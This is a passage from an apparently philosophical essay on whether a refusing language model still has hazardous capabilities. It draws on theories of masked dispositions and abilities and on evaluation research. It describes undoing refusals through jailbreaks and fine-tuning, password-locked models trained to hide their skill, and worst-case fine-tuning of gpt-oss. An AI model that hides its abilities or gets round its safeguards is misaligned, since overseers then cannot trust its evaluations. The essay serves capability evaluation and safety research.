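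Handfield and Bird doubt that this is coherent, and think it would create a *privileging problem* even if it were. They are concerned with people who follow rules. Someone who adds 189 and 277 but forgets to carry may answer 456 instead of 466. If that person is disposed to give both answers, we need a reason to say that they are following the rule for addition and not a strange rule that gives 456. The problem is less pressing for a model, because nobody has to choose between its two dispositions. A developer needs to know about both, since the disposition to refuse determines what most users see and the disposition to help matters if the refusal fails. Handfield and Bird also find it much less implausible that one thing could have two *probabilistic* dispositions with incompatible results, and a language model's answers usually involve chance.

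### Rusting aluminum and falling birds

Choi argues that if internal blockers leave dispositions in place, ordinary things will have absurd dispositions. Aluminum has the same kind of microstructure that disposes other metals to corrode, but when moist air reaches it, a dense skin of aluminum oxide forms and protects the metal underneath. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminum should be disposed to corrode, with the oxide skin masking the disposition. Similarly, a healthy bird has weight, which disposes things to fall, so it should be disposed to drop out of the sky, with its ability to fly as the mask.

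Clarke replies that some internal blockers mask a disposition, while others remove it. Choi finds this inadequate without a principled way to tell the two kinds apart.

Fara's rule about permanence is one candidate. It gives the right answer for a brick, which we could describe, unnaturally, as a ball with extra material around it that stops it from rolling. The extra material is permanent, so the brick is not disposed to roll. But Choi imagines a brick that regularly changes from rectangular to spherical and back. While it is rectangular, it still isn't disposed to roll, even though that shape is temporary. So an internal blocker can be temporary without being a mask. The example leaves open whether a permanent internal blocker can be a mask. Under Fara's rule it can't, and this part of the rule counts against a refusing model having the capability.

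### Kittle's test

Kittle starts by observing that a stimulus and a response do not pick out a single disposition. Ally, a metallurgist, sorts metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when dropped from about 1.5 meters. She tests them in her laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero. A rod that goes on the "disposed to break" pile there would go on the other pile in her kitchen, although the rod hasn't changed and Ally uses the same words. She is ascribing two dispositions, which differ in what Kittle calls their *definitional circumstances*. These circumstances only specify which disposition we are talking about and may still contain masks, whereas the strategy of "getting specific" adds conditions in order to exclude masks.

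This makes the bird less puzzling. It probably is disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometers. But it sounds absurd to say that it is disposed to fall in the same circumstances in which it is disposed to fly.

Dispositions also differ in *modal strength*, which is roughly how often a thing must give the response to count as having the disposition. Something soluble has to dissolve almost every time, but a man may count as irascible if provocation makes him angry only half the time. If a bird has to fly in 90 percent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10 percent or fewer is enough. Kittle combines the two ideas into a test:

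> It is absurd to attribute two opposing dispositions to one thing if both have high modal strength and the circumstances that define one are the same as, or fall within, those that define the other.

The football case passes the test. Even the best players score only some of the time, so we might say a child has the ability to carry the ball all the way if they succeed 30 percent of the time. We might also say the child is disposed to drop the ball if they drop it 20 percent of the time. Because both thresholds are low, the child can have both dispositions in the same games, and dropping the ball masks the ability to score when it interferes with a run.

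To see what the test implies for a refusing model, suppose that someone sends it 10,000 requests for hazardous help, some in unusual contexts, and that it gives a useful answer whenever it does not refuse. The numbers are invented.

| Requests | Number | Refused | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8,000 | 7,992 (99.9%) | 8 (0.1%) |
| In unusual contexts | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,200 (60%) |
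| All | 10,000 | 8,792 (87.9%) | 1,208 (12.1%) |

Whether the model is disposed to help depends on which circumstances define that disposition. If we count only direct requests, the model is disposed to refuse, and it can be disposed to help as well only if one useful answer in a thousand is enough. Kittle thinks thresholds depend partly on why we are classifying things. Someone classifying models by how dangerous they are might accept this threshold, though it would be silly for most abilities. At that rate, a person who sent a direct request 1,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one useful answer, if the attempts were independent.

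If we count only the unusual contexts, the model helps 60 percent of the time. It can easily have this disposition while also being disposed to refuse direct requests, but then the refusal doesn't mask anything, because the two dispositions belong to different circumstances. In the same way, a bird is disposed to fly over a field and to fall in a vacuum.

The refusal can be a mask only if the circumstances that define the model's disposition to help include both kinds of request, direct ones among them. Across both kinds, the model helps about 12 percent of the time. In Kittle's parallel case, Clarke tends to drop the ball only in the rain, and wet games are among the games in which Clarke is able to score. If 12 percent is enough for a capability, the model has the capability, and its disposition to refuse can mask it on direct requests.

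The weak point is the 12 percent figure, because it depends on the mix of requests. If only 1 percent of requests had come in unusual contexts, the same model would have helped about 0.7 percent of the time. There is no natural way to count all the possible requests, so it is hard to say which mix is right. Masking also requires causal interference, which the rates cannot establish. Establishing it takes evidence that something in the model would have led to a useful answer to a direct request if the refusal had not stopped it.

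Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, argues that Kittle's distinction fails and that defenders of internal interferers still have no other. According to Turyn, Choi holds that the football player has a probabilistic disposition to score, so a failed run doesn't require an interferer, just as a coin doesn't require one to land heads. Choi could say the same about the model, which answers 0.1 percent of direct requests and 60 percent of unusual ones. On that view, it has no stronger disposition to answer direct requests than the 0.1 percent shows. Turyn accepts this account of football but not of intoxication, plausibly because we can compare a drunk person with the same person sober. A similar comparison is possible for a refusing model, because researchers have suppressed refusal in open models and seen the answers return. But refusal doesn't wear off by itself, as drunkenness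 does.

### Blockers that come out

Tugby's test is whether someone could remove the blocker without adding anything. Imagine a robot called Batfink that carries enough electric charge to kill anyone who touches it. A charge modulator disconnects the battery at the moment of contact, so the robot is safe to touch. Tugby thinks that Batfink is still disposed to electrocute people. If it were not, it would gain that disposition when an engineer took out the modulator. But the engineer would add nothing, and Batfink would gain only the lack of a modulator, or at most a new total structure made of parts it already had. Tugby doubts that an absence can give a thing a new disposition, and concludes that the battery gave Batfink this one all along.

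Tugby turns this into two conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internally finked disposition, and uses them for masks as well:

1. The thing has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition.
2. Someone could physically remove the interferer without otherwise making any positive change to the thing.

Aluminum is not disposed to rust by this test. It always forms an oxide skin, and the only way to prevent this is to turn the metal into something else, such as an alloy, which has new positive properties. At most, aluminum could *become* disposed to rust, much as a knife-shaped piece of butter could cut wood if it turned into steel. The brick is not disposed to roll, because it has no spherical part in the everyday sense of "part". The bird satisfies both conditions, and Tugby accepts the result. A flying bird has to work hard to stay in the air, so it is not absurd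 to say that it is disposed to fall.

The Batfink argument depends on the disputed claim that absences cannot help to ground a disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis declines to restrict causal bases to positive properties, because absences also make a causal difference to what happens. Someone who agrees with him can say that lacking a modulator is part of the basis of a new disposition. Lewis himself accepts internal finks, but for other reasons.

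Even if Tugby is right about robots, the conditions are awkward to apply to a neural network. The clearest case is the small letter-counting model in which Jain and colleagues restored an old skill by deleting a few neurons, which is much like taking out a modulator. In chat models, researchers have usually suppressed a direction, which is not a component. It is unclear whether this removes something or replaces it, since altering a weight only changes its value. Turyn describes a similar condition from Gabriele Contessa, under which no part of a thing may gain a new intrinsic property when the interferer is removed. Contessa means only natural properties, and a slightly different value for one weight among billions probably isn't one. But training a refusing model until it matched its helpful-only counterpart would change many weights and might teach it something new, which would be more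 like making an alloy.

On balance, the model is more like the strong man than like aluminum. Aluminum forms its protective skin by the same reaction with oxygen that would otherwise corrode it, so there is no aluminum without the protection. A language model can exist without refusal training, which developers usually add after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. The strong man's muscles likewise do not depend on the property that drains them. But he loses his strength when he touches the weight, whereas a model loses nothing by reading a request. A closer match would be a strong man whose hands will not close around a barbell. If refusal training also altered the model's knowledge, however, the model would be more like a man whose muscles had weakened as well.

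*Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks* (Choi 2019) raises another challenge for defenders of internal masks. It considers a finkish lack with an internal cause, in which one of the thing's own properties would supply the missing disposition. Choi argues that the reasons people give for accepting internal blockers put pressure on them to reject these internal suppliers, even though the two cases are largely symmetrical. Suppose a language model has no answer ready when it reads a question, but works one out step by step. We would say that it could already answer the question, not that its reasoning gave it the ability. But if we count what the model's own workings would supply as part of what it can do, it is tempting to say that we should exclude what they would block.

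### The part that carries the knowledge

Someone who rejects internal masks can still hold that the disposition is masked if they attribute it to a part of the model. Johnston's examples suggest this approach. In one, a transparent object has a green surface, but its interior glows orange so intensely that the surface never looks green. Johnston counts the glow as a mask even though it comes from within the object, because the disposition to look green belongs to the surface and the glow is extrinsic to the *surface*. The shy chameleon's skin blushes because of the chameleon's psychology, and Johnston similarly treats being the skin of such an animal as an extrinsic property of the skin.

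Handfield and Bird reason in the same way about the uranium pile. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down. The uranium with its raised boron rods is also disposed to melt down, but finkishly, because a fail-safe mechanism outside them would drop the rods. The uranium, rods and mechanism together have no such disposition. One can therefore follow Handfield and Bird in saying that the whole refusing model lacks the disposition to help, and still hold that a part of it has a masked disposition to help. The blocker would be inside the model but outside the part that carries the hazardous knowledge, so it would meet even Johnston's requirement.

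This reply requires the knowledge and the refusal to depend on different features of the network. Experiments on the insides of models give it some support, since suppressing refusal does little harm to most other abilities, but they mostly locate the refusal, not the knowledge. If the knowledge is spread across the whole network, it may depend on many of the same weights that produce refusals. The blocker would then not be clearly outside the part of the network that carries the knowledge.

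The part must also be able to produce the manifestation. Handfield and Bird raise this difficulty with a pocket calculator that has a ten-digit display and an equally limited memory. Adding long numbers means adding one pair of digits at a time and carrying, which probably requires memory. The processor alone may therefore not have much of a disposition to add long numbers, even though it is natural to say that it could add any two numbers and that only the display and memory hold it back. Similarly, a group of neurons that encodes facts about nerve agents cannot write instructions by itself. At most, it is disposed to produce activations that the rest of the network could turn into instructions, and anyone who calls that a capability to help with a weapon would have to explain why.

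A larger part would avoid this difficulty if the bearer were the whole network except for whatever produces the refusals. That part can read a question, plan an answer and write it out. Researchers test something close to this when they remove a refusal direction and let the model respond. A good answer is then better evidence for the reply than a probe that finds the relevant facts in the activations, because it shows the part producing the manifestation. But removing one refusal direction may leave others at work. A direction is also closer to what Handfield and Bird call a complex of properties, which we separate from the rest only in thought. It is not a region of the network in the way that a surface is a region of an object.

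Handfield and Bird think that the privileging problem then returns, because we need a reason to let one part determine what the whole can do. We could just as well leave out the model's knowledge of chemistry and say that the remainder is disposed to give useless answers. They suggest that an evolutionary account of biological function might pick out the right part of a brain. For a model, the history of its training might pick out the right part. If the network acquired the knowledge first, and the developer later trained it to refuse in order to stop it from sharing that knowledge, we have a reason to treat the refusal as the interferer. This works only if the knowledge survived the later training. If refusal training destroyed or badly damaged it, the part with the masked disposition existed only in the earlier model.

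## Refusal as not trying, and the model that would never try

A refusal can also be described more simply, as the model not trying. On this description, training doesn't block the capability. An excellent swimmer who sits on the bank all afternoon can still swim, and nothing is masking that ability. Similarly, a model might be able to help with a nerve agent but never try to, in which case there is no need to look for a mask inside or outside the model.

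This description changes the stimulus for a model's capability from a request to the model's own trying. Philosophers who explain human abilities as dispositions often make the same choice. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) describe the "new dispositionalists", including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, for whom an ability is a disposition to respond in a certain way to one's own *trying*. Pruss (2013), in *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism*, gives Fara's version: a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they have a disposition to do it when they try to do it in those circumstances. If trying is the stimulus, a refusing model has not undergone it, so its failure to help is no more surprising than a fragile glass staying whole when nobody has hit it.

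### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin build their account of model abilities on this idea. They start from an old analysis of human ability, which G. E. Moore defended in the early twentieth century: you can do something if you would do it if you chose to, or tried to. Their version for models is roughly this:

> A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across the queries for X, the model succeeds in doing X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

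They call an output directed at X a case of "trying" to do X, without assuming that the model has a will or intentions. To test whether a model is trying, they propose changing the input and seeing how the output responds. If the model is trying to do X, its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the user writes "the sum of" instead of a plus sign.

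The test gives a clear result for an ordinary refusal. Suppose a user asks how to make one nerve agent and the model says it can't help. If the user names a different nerve agent, real instructions would change but the refusal stays the same, so the output is not directed at giving instructions. It is better explained as directed at declining dangerous requests, which correctly predicts that the model will answer if the user asks about table salt instead.

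A model can also try and fail, for example by offering a procedure that changes appropriately with the chemical but would never work. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In a task such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, and behavior alone can't always settle which explanation is best. A vague lecture on general chemistry might be a weak attempt to answer or a polite way of declining. Harding and Sharadin think researchers may have to look inside the model to decide such cases.

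An evaluator who follows this method collects outputs under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. The table shows why this matters, using invented results for two models given 1,000 hazardous requests each.

| Model | Attempts | Useful answers | Success per request | Success per attempt |
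|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but trained to refuse | 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Willing but barely capable | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A test that counted only useful answers would give both models the same score. But eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The attempts may also be unrepresentative, for example if the model attempts only the easier requests because they look less dangerous. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

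### What training changes

Many developers have trained models to refuse by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training of the first. Harding and Sharadin claim that for most capabilities, this training leaves "if the model tries, it succeeds" intact but makes attempts rare. They therefore distinguish it from a perfect filter, which masks the model's ability by stopping the result when the model does try.

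They give several reasons for thinking that the ability survives. Refusal training changes the weights much less than the earlier training did, and the usual algorithms penalize large departures from the model's original outputs. Certain prompts get around the refusals, and a little fine-tuning can undo them. These are good reasons to expect little damage, but a developer who trained for much longer, or with a weaker penalty, could not rely on the first two.

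Epifantsev and colleagues' multiple-choice results come closer to measuring how well a model does when it tries. Their models did about as well on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on other questions, as we would expect if training had changed only whether they tried. But a model could still choose the right letter after losing some of its ability to write out an answer.

Prompts can also affect whether a model tries a task and how likely it is to succeed when it does. According to Harding and Sharadin, asking a model to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it tries, while showing it a few solved examples can get it to try the intended task instead of a different one. A model may therefore do poorly on a harmless test because it didn't try the intended task, even with no safeguard involved.

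### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, separate what a model can do from what it tends to attempt by looking at what makes a behavior more or less likely. They treat both as dispositions. A *capability* varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. A *propensity* varies with incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. They write the probability of a behavior *v* as

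> *p*(*v* | π, θ),

where π stands for the features of the context and θ for the properties of the system. To measure either kind of disposition, an evaluator keeps the system fixed and varies the relevant part of π.

For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve showing where the model starts to fail, much as one might measure a glass's fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. For a propensity to give forbidden advice, they suggest varying how urgent the user's need seems, how the user justifies the request and whether the model appears to be under supervision, none of which makes the advice harder to write.

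On this account, a refusal normally reflects a propensity. If an evaluator makes a hazardous task easier and the model refuses just as often, difficulty was probably not the reason. If it refuses less often when the user seems to have a better reason for asking, incentives probably explain the refusals. Difficulty and incentives can be hard to vary separately, since a more detailed request may both demand more of the model and make the user look more dangerous.

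The two accounts agree about most refusals but treat them differently. Harding and Sharadin ask what happens when the model tries, so they can exclude refusals one by one. Voudouris and colleagues look at how the probability of a useful answer changes across contexts. If a model refuses every version of a hazardous task, that probability stays near zero however hard the task is, and the evaluator can't infer the model's capability from it. The evaluator first has to find incentives under which the model attempts the task.

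### Fara's masked abilities

Fara thinks that abilities, like dispositions, can be masked. Turyn quotes Fara's definition, on which a person's ability to do something in certain circumstances is masked if and only if:

1. the person tries to do it;
2. they are in those circumstances;
3. they keep the ability while trying;
4. they do not succeed.

A refusing model fails the first condition, so its ability is not masked under Fara's definition. If the model writes a useful answer and a filter withholds it, all four conditions hold, at least if success means that the user gets the answer. A model that starts giving real instructions, then stops and apologizes, is harder to classify, but it seems to have tried, and if it could have finished, its ability was masked. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues did, would then sometimes mask an ability, but training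 it to refuse from the first word would not.

Turyn objects to the first condition with an example from the philosopher Ann Whittle. Ben is an excellent swimmer, but someone has tied him to a chair, and he watches as a child drowns. If he struggles against the ropes, he is trying, and Fara's definition correctly implies that his ability to save the child is masked. If he sees that struggling is pointless and sits still, the definition implies that his ability isn't masked, even though the same ropes are holding him.

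A model with both refusal training and an output filter is like Ben sitting still. It doesn't try to answer, but if it did, the filter would stop the answer. Turyn (2021), in *Masked Abilities and Manipulation Arguments*, handles such cases by defining masked abilities the same way as masked fragility, in terms of what *would* happen if the agent tried. On this definition, the filter masks the model's ability even when the model refuses.

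The refusal training still doesn't count as a mask. If the model would succeed as often when it tried as it would have without the training, then the training hasn't reduced its success rate, as a mask would. So dropping Fara's first condition changes whether filters count as masks, but not whether refusals do, as long as trying remains the stimulus. If the stimulus is the user's request instead, the training does reduce the success rate and could again count as a mask.

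Turyn also follows Vihvelin in distinguishing *narrow* abilities, which depend only on an agent's intrinsic properties, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. In the thesis, only wide abilities can be masked, and a narrow ability can only be altered or removed. Refusal training changes the weights, which are intrinsic to the model, so on this view it either leaves the narrow ability alone or damages it.

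### When no prompt would make the model try

Harding and Sharadin raise a difficult case against their own account. Suppose that refusal training worked perfectly, so that a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. But the model may still be such that it would succeed if it tried, and their analysis then implies that it still has the ability. They called the case hypothetical in 2024, and most jailbreaks still got past a model's own training in Anthropic's tests the following year.

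The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer used cases of this kind against the conditional analysis of human abilities in the 1960s. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) retell Lehrer's example in *Agentive Modals*. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological fear of red candy and nothing could induce him to take a piece. He seems unable to take one. Yet if he tried, he would presumably succeed, because in the closest situation where he tries, he doesn't have the phobia. In a variant based on Chisholm, Len is in a coma. If he tried to take a walk, he would be conscious, and so he would walk. But he can't take a walk.

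Mandelkern and colleagues are not certain the conditional about Larry is true, because he has a phobia. Harding and Sharadin have a similar doubt about the perfectly trained model. Their notion of "trying" is so minimal that they are unsure whether there is any definite fact about what would happen if the model tried.

Their way of identifying models makes this doubt more serious. Len would still be Len if he were awake. But if a model is defined by its architecture and weights, changing the weights to make it try gives us a different model. The attempt would have to come from the same weights, by chance. Most sampling procedures leave at least a small probability of an unusual opening, so "would never try" may mean "would try so rarely that nobody would ever see it". The conditional is then about what would follow such an opening. The models that Qi and colleagues tested often continued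 with harmful text when they did not begin with a refusal. A perfectly trained model might instead return to refusing after a few words, and it is hard to say whether it would have tried.

### Practically available actions

Harding and Sharadin suggest a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, whose analysis of "can" is roughly as follows:

> A person can do X if and only if some action A is practically available to them, and if they tried to do A, they would do X.

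This makes two changes to the old analysis. First, the action A need not be X itself. A person who gets too nervous to dance when they try may still be able to dance by attending to something else. Second, A has to be available. If Larry's phobia is so severe that we can't entertain the possibility of his trying to take a candy, trying isn't available to him, and the analysis implies that he can't take one.

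According to Mandelkern and colleagues, in most contexts an action is available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way to do X or to avoid doing X. Such a decision usually requires knowledge. Suppose Lizzie has one chance to press one of a hundred buttons, and only one wins a prize. She can press any button, including the winning one, but it isn't clearly true that she is able to win, because she doesn't know which one it is. Similarly, if a model could output every sentence of a correct procedure but had no way to pick out the right sentences, that ability alone would not enable it to give the procedure.

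Which actions count as available also depends on the conversation. When Ann invites John to dinner, he says, "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie." This sounds true, although he would succeed if he tried to go. He has decided against dinner, so it doesn't count as an available action in this context. But Ann can reply that he is able to come, since he could skip the movie, and that also sounds true.

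A model's "I can't help with that" may work the same way. People often say "can't" about things they have ruled out, so the refusal need not be a false report about the model's knowledge. For the same reason, a listener learns little from it about whether the model could have answered. A developer who asks what the model could do if its refusals failed is in Ann's position, because the developer is again treating the excluded action as an option.

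Harding and Sharadin suggest reading availability as probability for a text-only model, since such a model doesn't make decisions like what to have for dinner. An action is available to a model, in given conditions, to the extent that the model is likely to produce some output that counts as doing it. We have to add up the probabilities of all such outputs, because any single long answer is extremely unlikely even from a model that doesn't refuse. A 600-token answer in which each token had a probability of one half would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸¹.

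The repair handles the two perfect safeguards as Harding and Sharadin want. A perfect filter doesn't change the probability that the model writes a harmful answer, so the action stays available and the model keeps its ability. Perfect refusal training reduces that probability to almost nothing for every input, so the action isn't available and the ability is gone. Under the repair, a model that would never attempt a harmful task directly would still have the ability if it would produce the same harmful text while trying to do something else.

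Availability comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Suppose a model attempts a hazardous task once in a million requests. A user who asks 100 times has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing an attempt, but ten million such requests across all users would produce about ten attempts on average. The action is practically unavailable to that one user but still available to all users combined.

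A deeper problem is that a low probability can have different explanations. A pharmacist who would never poison a customer, whatever anyone offered or threatened, is as unlikely to do it as Larry is to take a red candy. Yet we would normally say that the pharmacist *could* poison someone and won't, whereas Larry can't take the candy. If availability is just probability, there is no difference between the two cases. Mandelkern and colleagues give a similar example, in which Susie, a small child, is clearly able to say "The world is everything that is the case" but is very unlikely to. Harding and Sharadin could reply that their analysis lets the input vary, and that Susie would probably say it if asked. That reply doesn't help with the pharmacist, who wouldn't poison anyone whatever the request.

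It isn't obvious whether a perfectly trained model would be more like Larry or the pharmacist. We distinguish the two partly by whether the refusal comes from a fear that overrides their judgment or from the judgment itself, and it is unclear what the corresponding difference in a model would be. Returning to the original definition and asking whether the model could reasonably decide to help is circular, because the question uses "could" again. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, argue that even the best recent conditional accounts take for granted the ability to perform basic actions. Reading availability as probability avoids the circularity but loses the difference between being unable and being completely unwilling.

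### Where the descriptions disagree

For an ordinary refusing model whose knowledge is intact, the masking and not-trying descriptions usually differ only in wording. Someone who accepts internal masks says the model has the capability and its training masks it. Someone who prefers Harding and Sharadin's account says the model has the ability and seldom tries to use it. Both expect useful answers when the model stops refusing, and would advise an evaluator to test it in conditions where it makes a real attempt. If training has destroyed the knowledge, both say the capability is gone.

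Handfield and Bird, who reject internal masks, think a lasting internal blocker removes even a capacity, so on their view the ordinary refusing model lacks the capability. The not-trying account avoids this conclusion because it doesn't treat the refusal as a blocker. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks the model can help but isn't convinced by the examples of football players and robots.

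The perfectly trained model divides the accounts in another way:

| Model | Masking, if masks can be internal | Simple conditional | Conditional with availability as probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge, sometimes tries | Capable | Capable | Capable |
| Has the knowledge, never tries | Capable | Capable, if the conditional is true | Not capable |
| Lacks the knowledge | Not capable | Not capable | Not capable |

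The repaired conditional groups the model in the second row with the one in the third, although their weights differ in a way that could matter later. Harding and Sharadin allow that a model's success after a little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. If fine-tuning quickly restored hazardous answers in the second model, they would have to say either that this evidence was misleading or that the model had had the ability all along.

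Voudouris and colleagues suggest a way to tell such models apart without getting a hazardous answer from either. They note that a system may be internally capable of designing a harmful chemical synthesis even though no safe test reveals it. They propose testing it on harmless tasks that make similar demands and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it until it breaks. The model with the knowledge should do better on these tasks than the one without it. The main difficulty is showing that the harmless tasks make the same demands.

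However, a model that would not answer in any *safe* test might still answer in an unsafe one. For a model that would not answer in any context, the extrapolation would predict a success rate that never occurs. That rate could still be a good estimate of how well the model would do if it attempted the task. The simple conditional describes this quantity, but the repaired one disregards it when attempts are too improbable.

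## What fine-tuning and jailbreaks show when they remove a refusal

Harmless tasks can only suggest how well a model would handle a hazardous one. A more direct test is to remove the refusal and see what happens. If the model then gives good answers, people usually conclude that it could have given them before. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A safeguarded model refuses hazardous requests.
2. Someone takes the safeguard away, and the model gives useful answers.
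3. Taking the safeguard away added nothing else that the answers needed.
4. So the model had the capability all along.

We reason this way about Johnston's packed cup. If someone takes out the packing and hits the cup, and it shatters, we conclude that it was already fragile. The third premise is easy to accept in this case because taking out the packing doesn't change the glass. It needs more care with a language model, because people remove refusals with further training or a specially written input, and either could contribute something to the answers.

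### What the removal could add

Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so it can give a model a new capability as well as remove a refusal. Suppose a model knows nothing about a virus, and someone fine-tunes it on research papers about the virus so that it stops refusing questions about it. The model may well answer correctly afterward, but only because it has learned from the papers. If we count the fine-tuning as part of the stimulus, this is a finkish lack, and the model is like Martin's dead wire, which becomes live because someone touches it. If the stimulus is the question alone, the model is more like a dead wire that an electrician connects between two tests. On either description, the model lacked the capability before the fine-tuning, so its refusal wasn't hiding one.

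A mixed case is harder to detect. A model might have the relevant knowledge, lose some of it during fine-tuning and relearn it from the new data, much as the glass in *Finkish Dispositions* swaps one basis for another when struck. This model would have had the capability before fine-tuning, as the removal argument concludes, but its new answers would not be good evidence of that.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it can contain the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore require the prompt to be "reasonable". They informally define a model as possessing a capability if it performs well with some prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. If the task is to translate French words, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste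 in a French-English dictionary. A model that needs the dictionary only mimics the capability, as the gold chalice mimics fragility when it would shatter only because of an angel.

Harding and Sharadin treat jailbreaks as changes in the background conditions. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so it can't give them a new basis for the capability. It can still mislead us about what the weights can do, mainly when the prompt supplies the knowledge or the model is right by luck. If the prompt contains no chemistry and the model reliably gives correct chemistry in reply, the chemistry must have come from the weights.

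Fine-tuning doesn't allow such a direct inference. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a second model, so its answers are only indirect evidence about the first. They see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. They suggest measuring how hard the capability is to bring out by how much computing the fine-tuning needed. The third premise then depends partly on how much the removal added.

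### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

By 2023, several groups had found that a little fine-tuning could undo safety training. One of them, led by Xiangyu Qi, found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could do this. Such data is unlikely to teach a model hazardous knowledge, so the result favors the third premise. But a model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that it isn't always clear in such experiments whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability or restores one the model had lost.

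To avoid this uncertainty, the researchers hid abilities themselves by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a model with 7 billion weights that could write good code learned to write code like a model with 1 billion when the password was missing. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

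On tasks that called for long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the capability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it took a few hundred examples. In the coding case, a single solved problem can't have taught the model to program. More plausibly, it showed the model which of its existing ways of answering to use.

Other results support this reading. When the researchers locked several subjects and fine-tuned on examples from only one, performance usually recovered in the others too, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics restored the others almost completely, though on MMLU the effect varied by subject. The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model they had learned to imitate. This raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks, although these answers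 were no better than what the locked models were already producing.

The experiments also show that a removal can fail even when the model certainly has the ability. Locked models fine-tuned on examples from a mediocre model did better than that model, but often stayed well below what they could do with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the locked models for correct answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there was little to reward. Fine-tuning on a subject that was never locked did little to recover ability in the locked subjects.

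In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried more removal methods on models with a new kind of password lock. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and prompting worked fairly well, but intervening on the models' activations was ineffective. An evaluator who tried only activation interventions would have missed abilities that the researchers knew were present.

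A password lock may be easier to undo than a real safeguard because it follows a simple rule. The researchers had also trained the models to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made those abilities unusually easy to bring out. They also worried that fine-tuning adds only a shallow lock, so they trained very small models that were locked from the beginning. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small.

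### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained harmful versions of the model internally. Anyone who downloaded the weights would be able to fine-tune the model, so testing only the released version would not show the worst it could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate kinds of training, one that only stopped the refusals and one that also tried to make the model more capable.

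The difference was clearest on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The version trained only to comply refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. A further version, with specialist training in biology and more practice with a web browser, scored higher on the written questions than human experts, who scored about 20 percent.

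The last version's rise from zero to above expert level only partly supports the removal argument, because that version differed from the released model in more than its refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the end of refusals and to the browser, and some to improved skill. Only the end of refusals reveals something the weights could already do. The browser changes the bearer of the capability from the weights alone to the weights with a search tool, and the training added skill that the weights had lacked. The version trained only to comply is the right one to compare with the released model if we want to know what the refusals were masking.

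The released model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so any gain from further training had to come from added capability. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, and its score on harder, professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. This suggests that extra training does not easily add a difficult capability to a model that has already had a lot of training. That makes it more likely that large gains after a refusal disappears come from a capability the model already had. The comparison with biology is not exact, because the training for biology and for hacking differed.

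OpenAI also used the removal argument in reverse, to argue that a model lacked a capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. That conclusion depends on the quality of the training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited and their tools were simple, and that someone might get more out of the model by giving it the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

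### Relearning after unlearning

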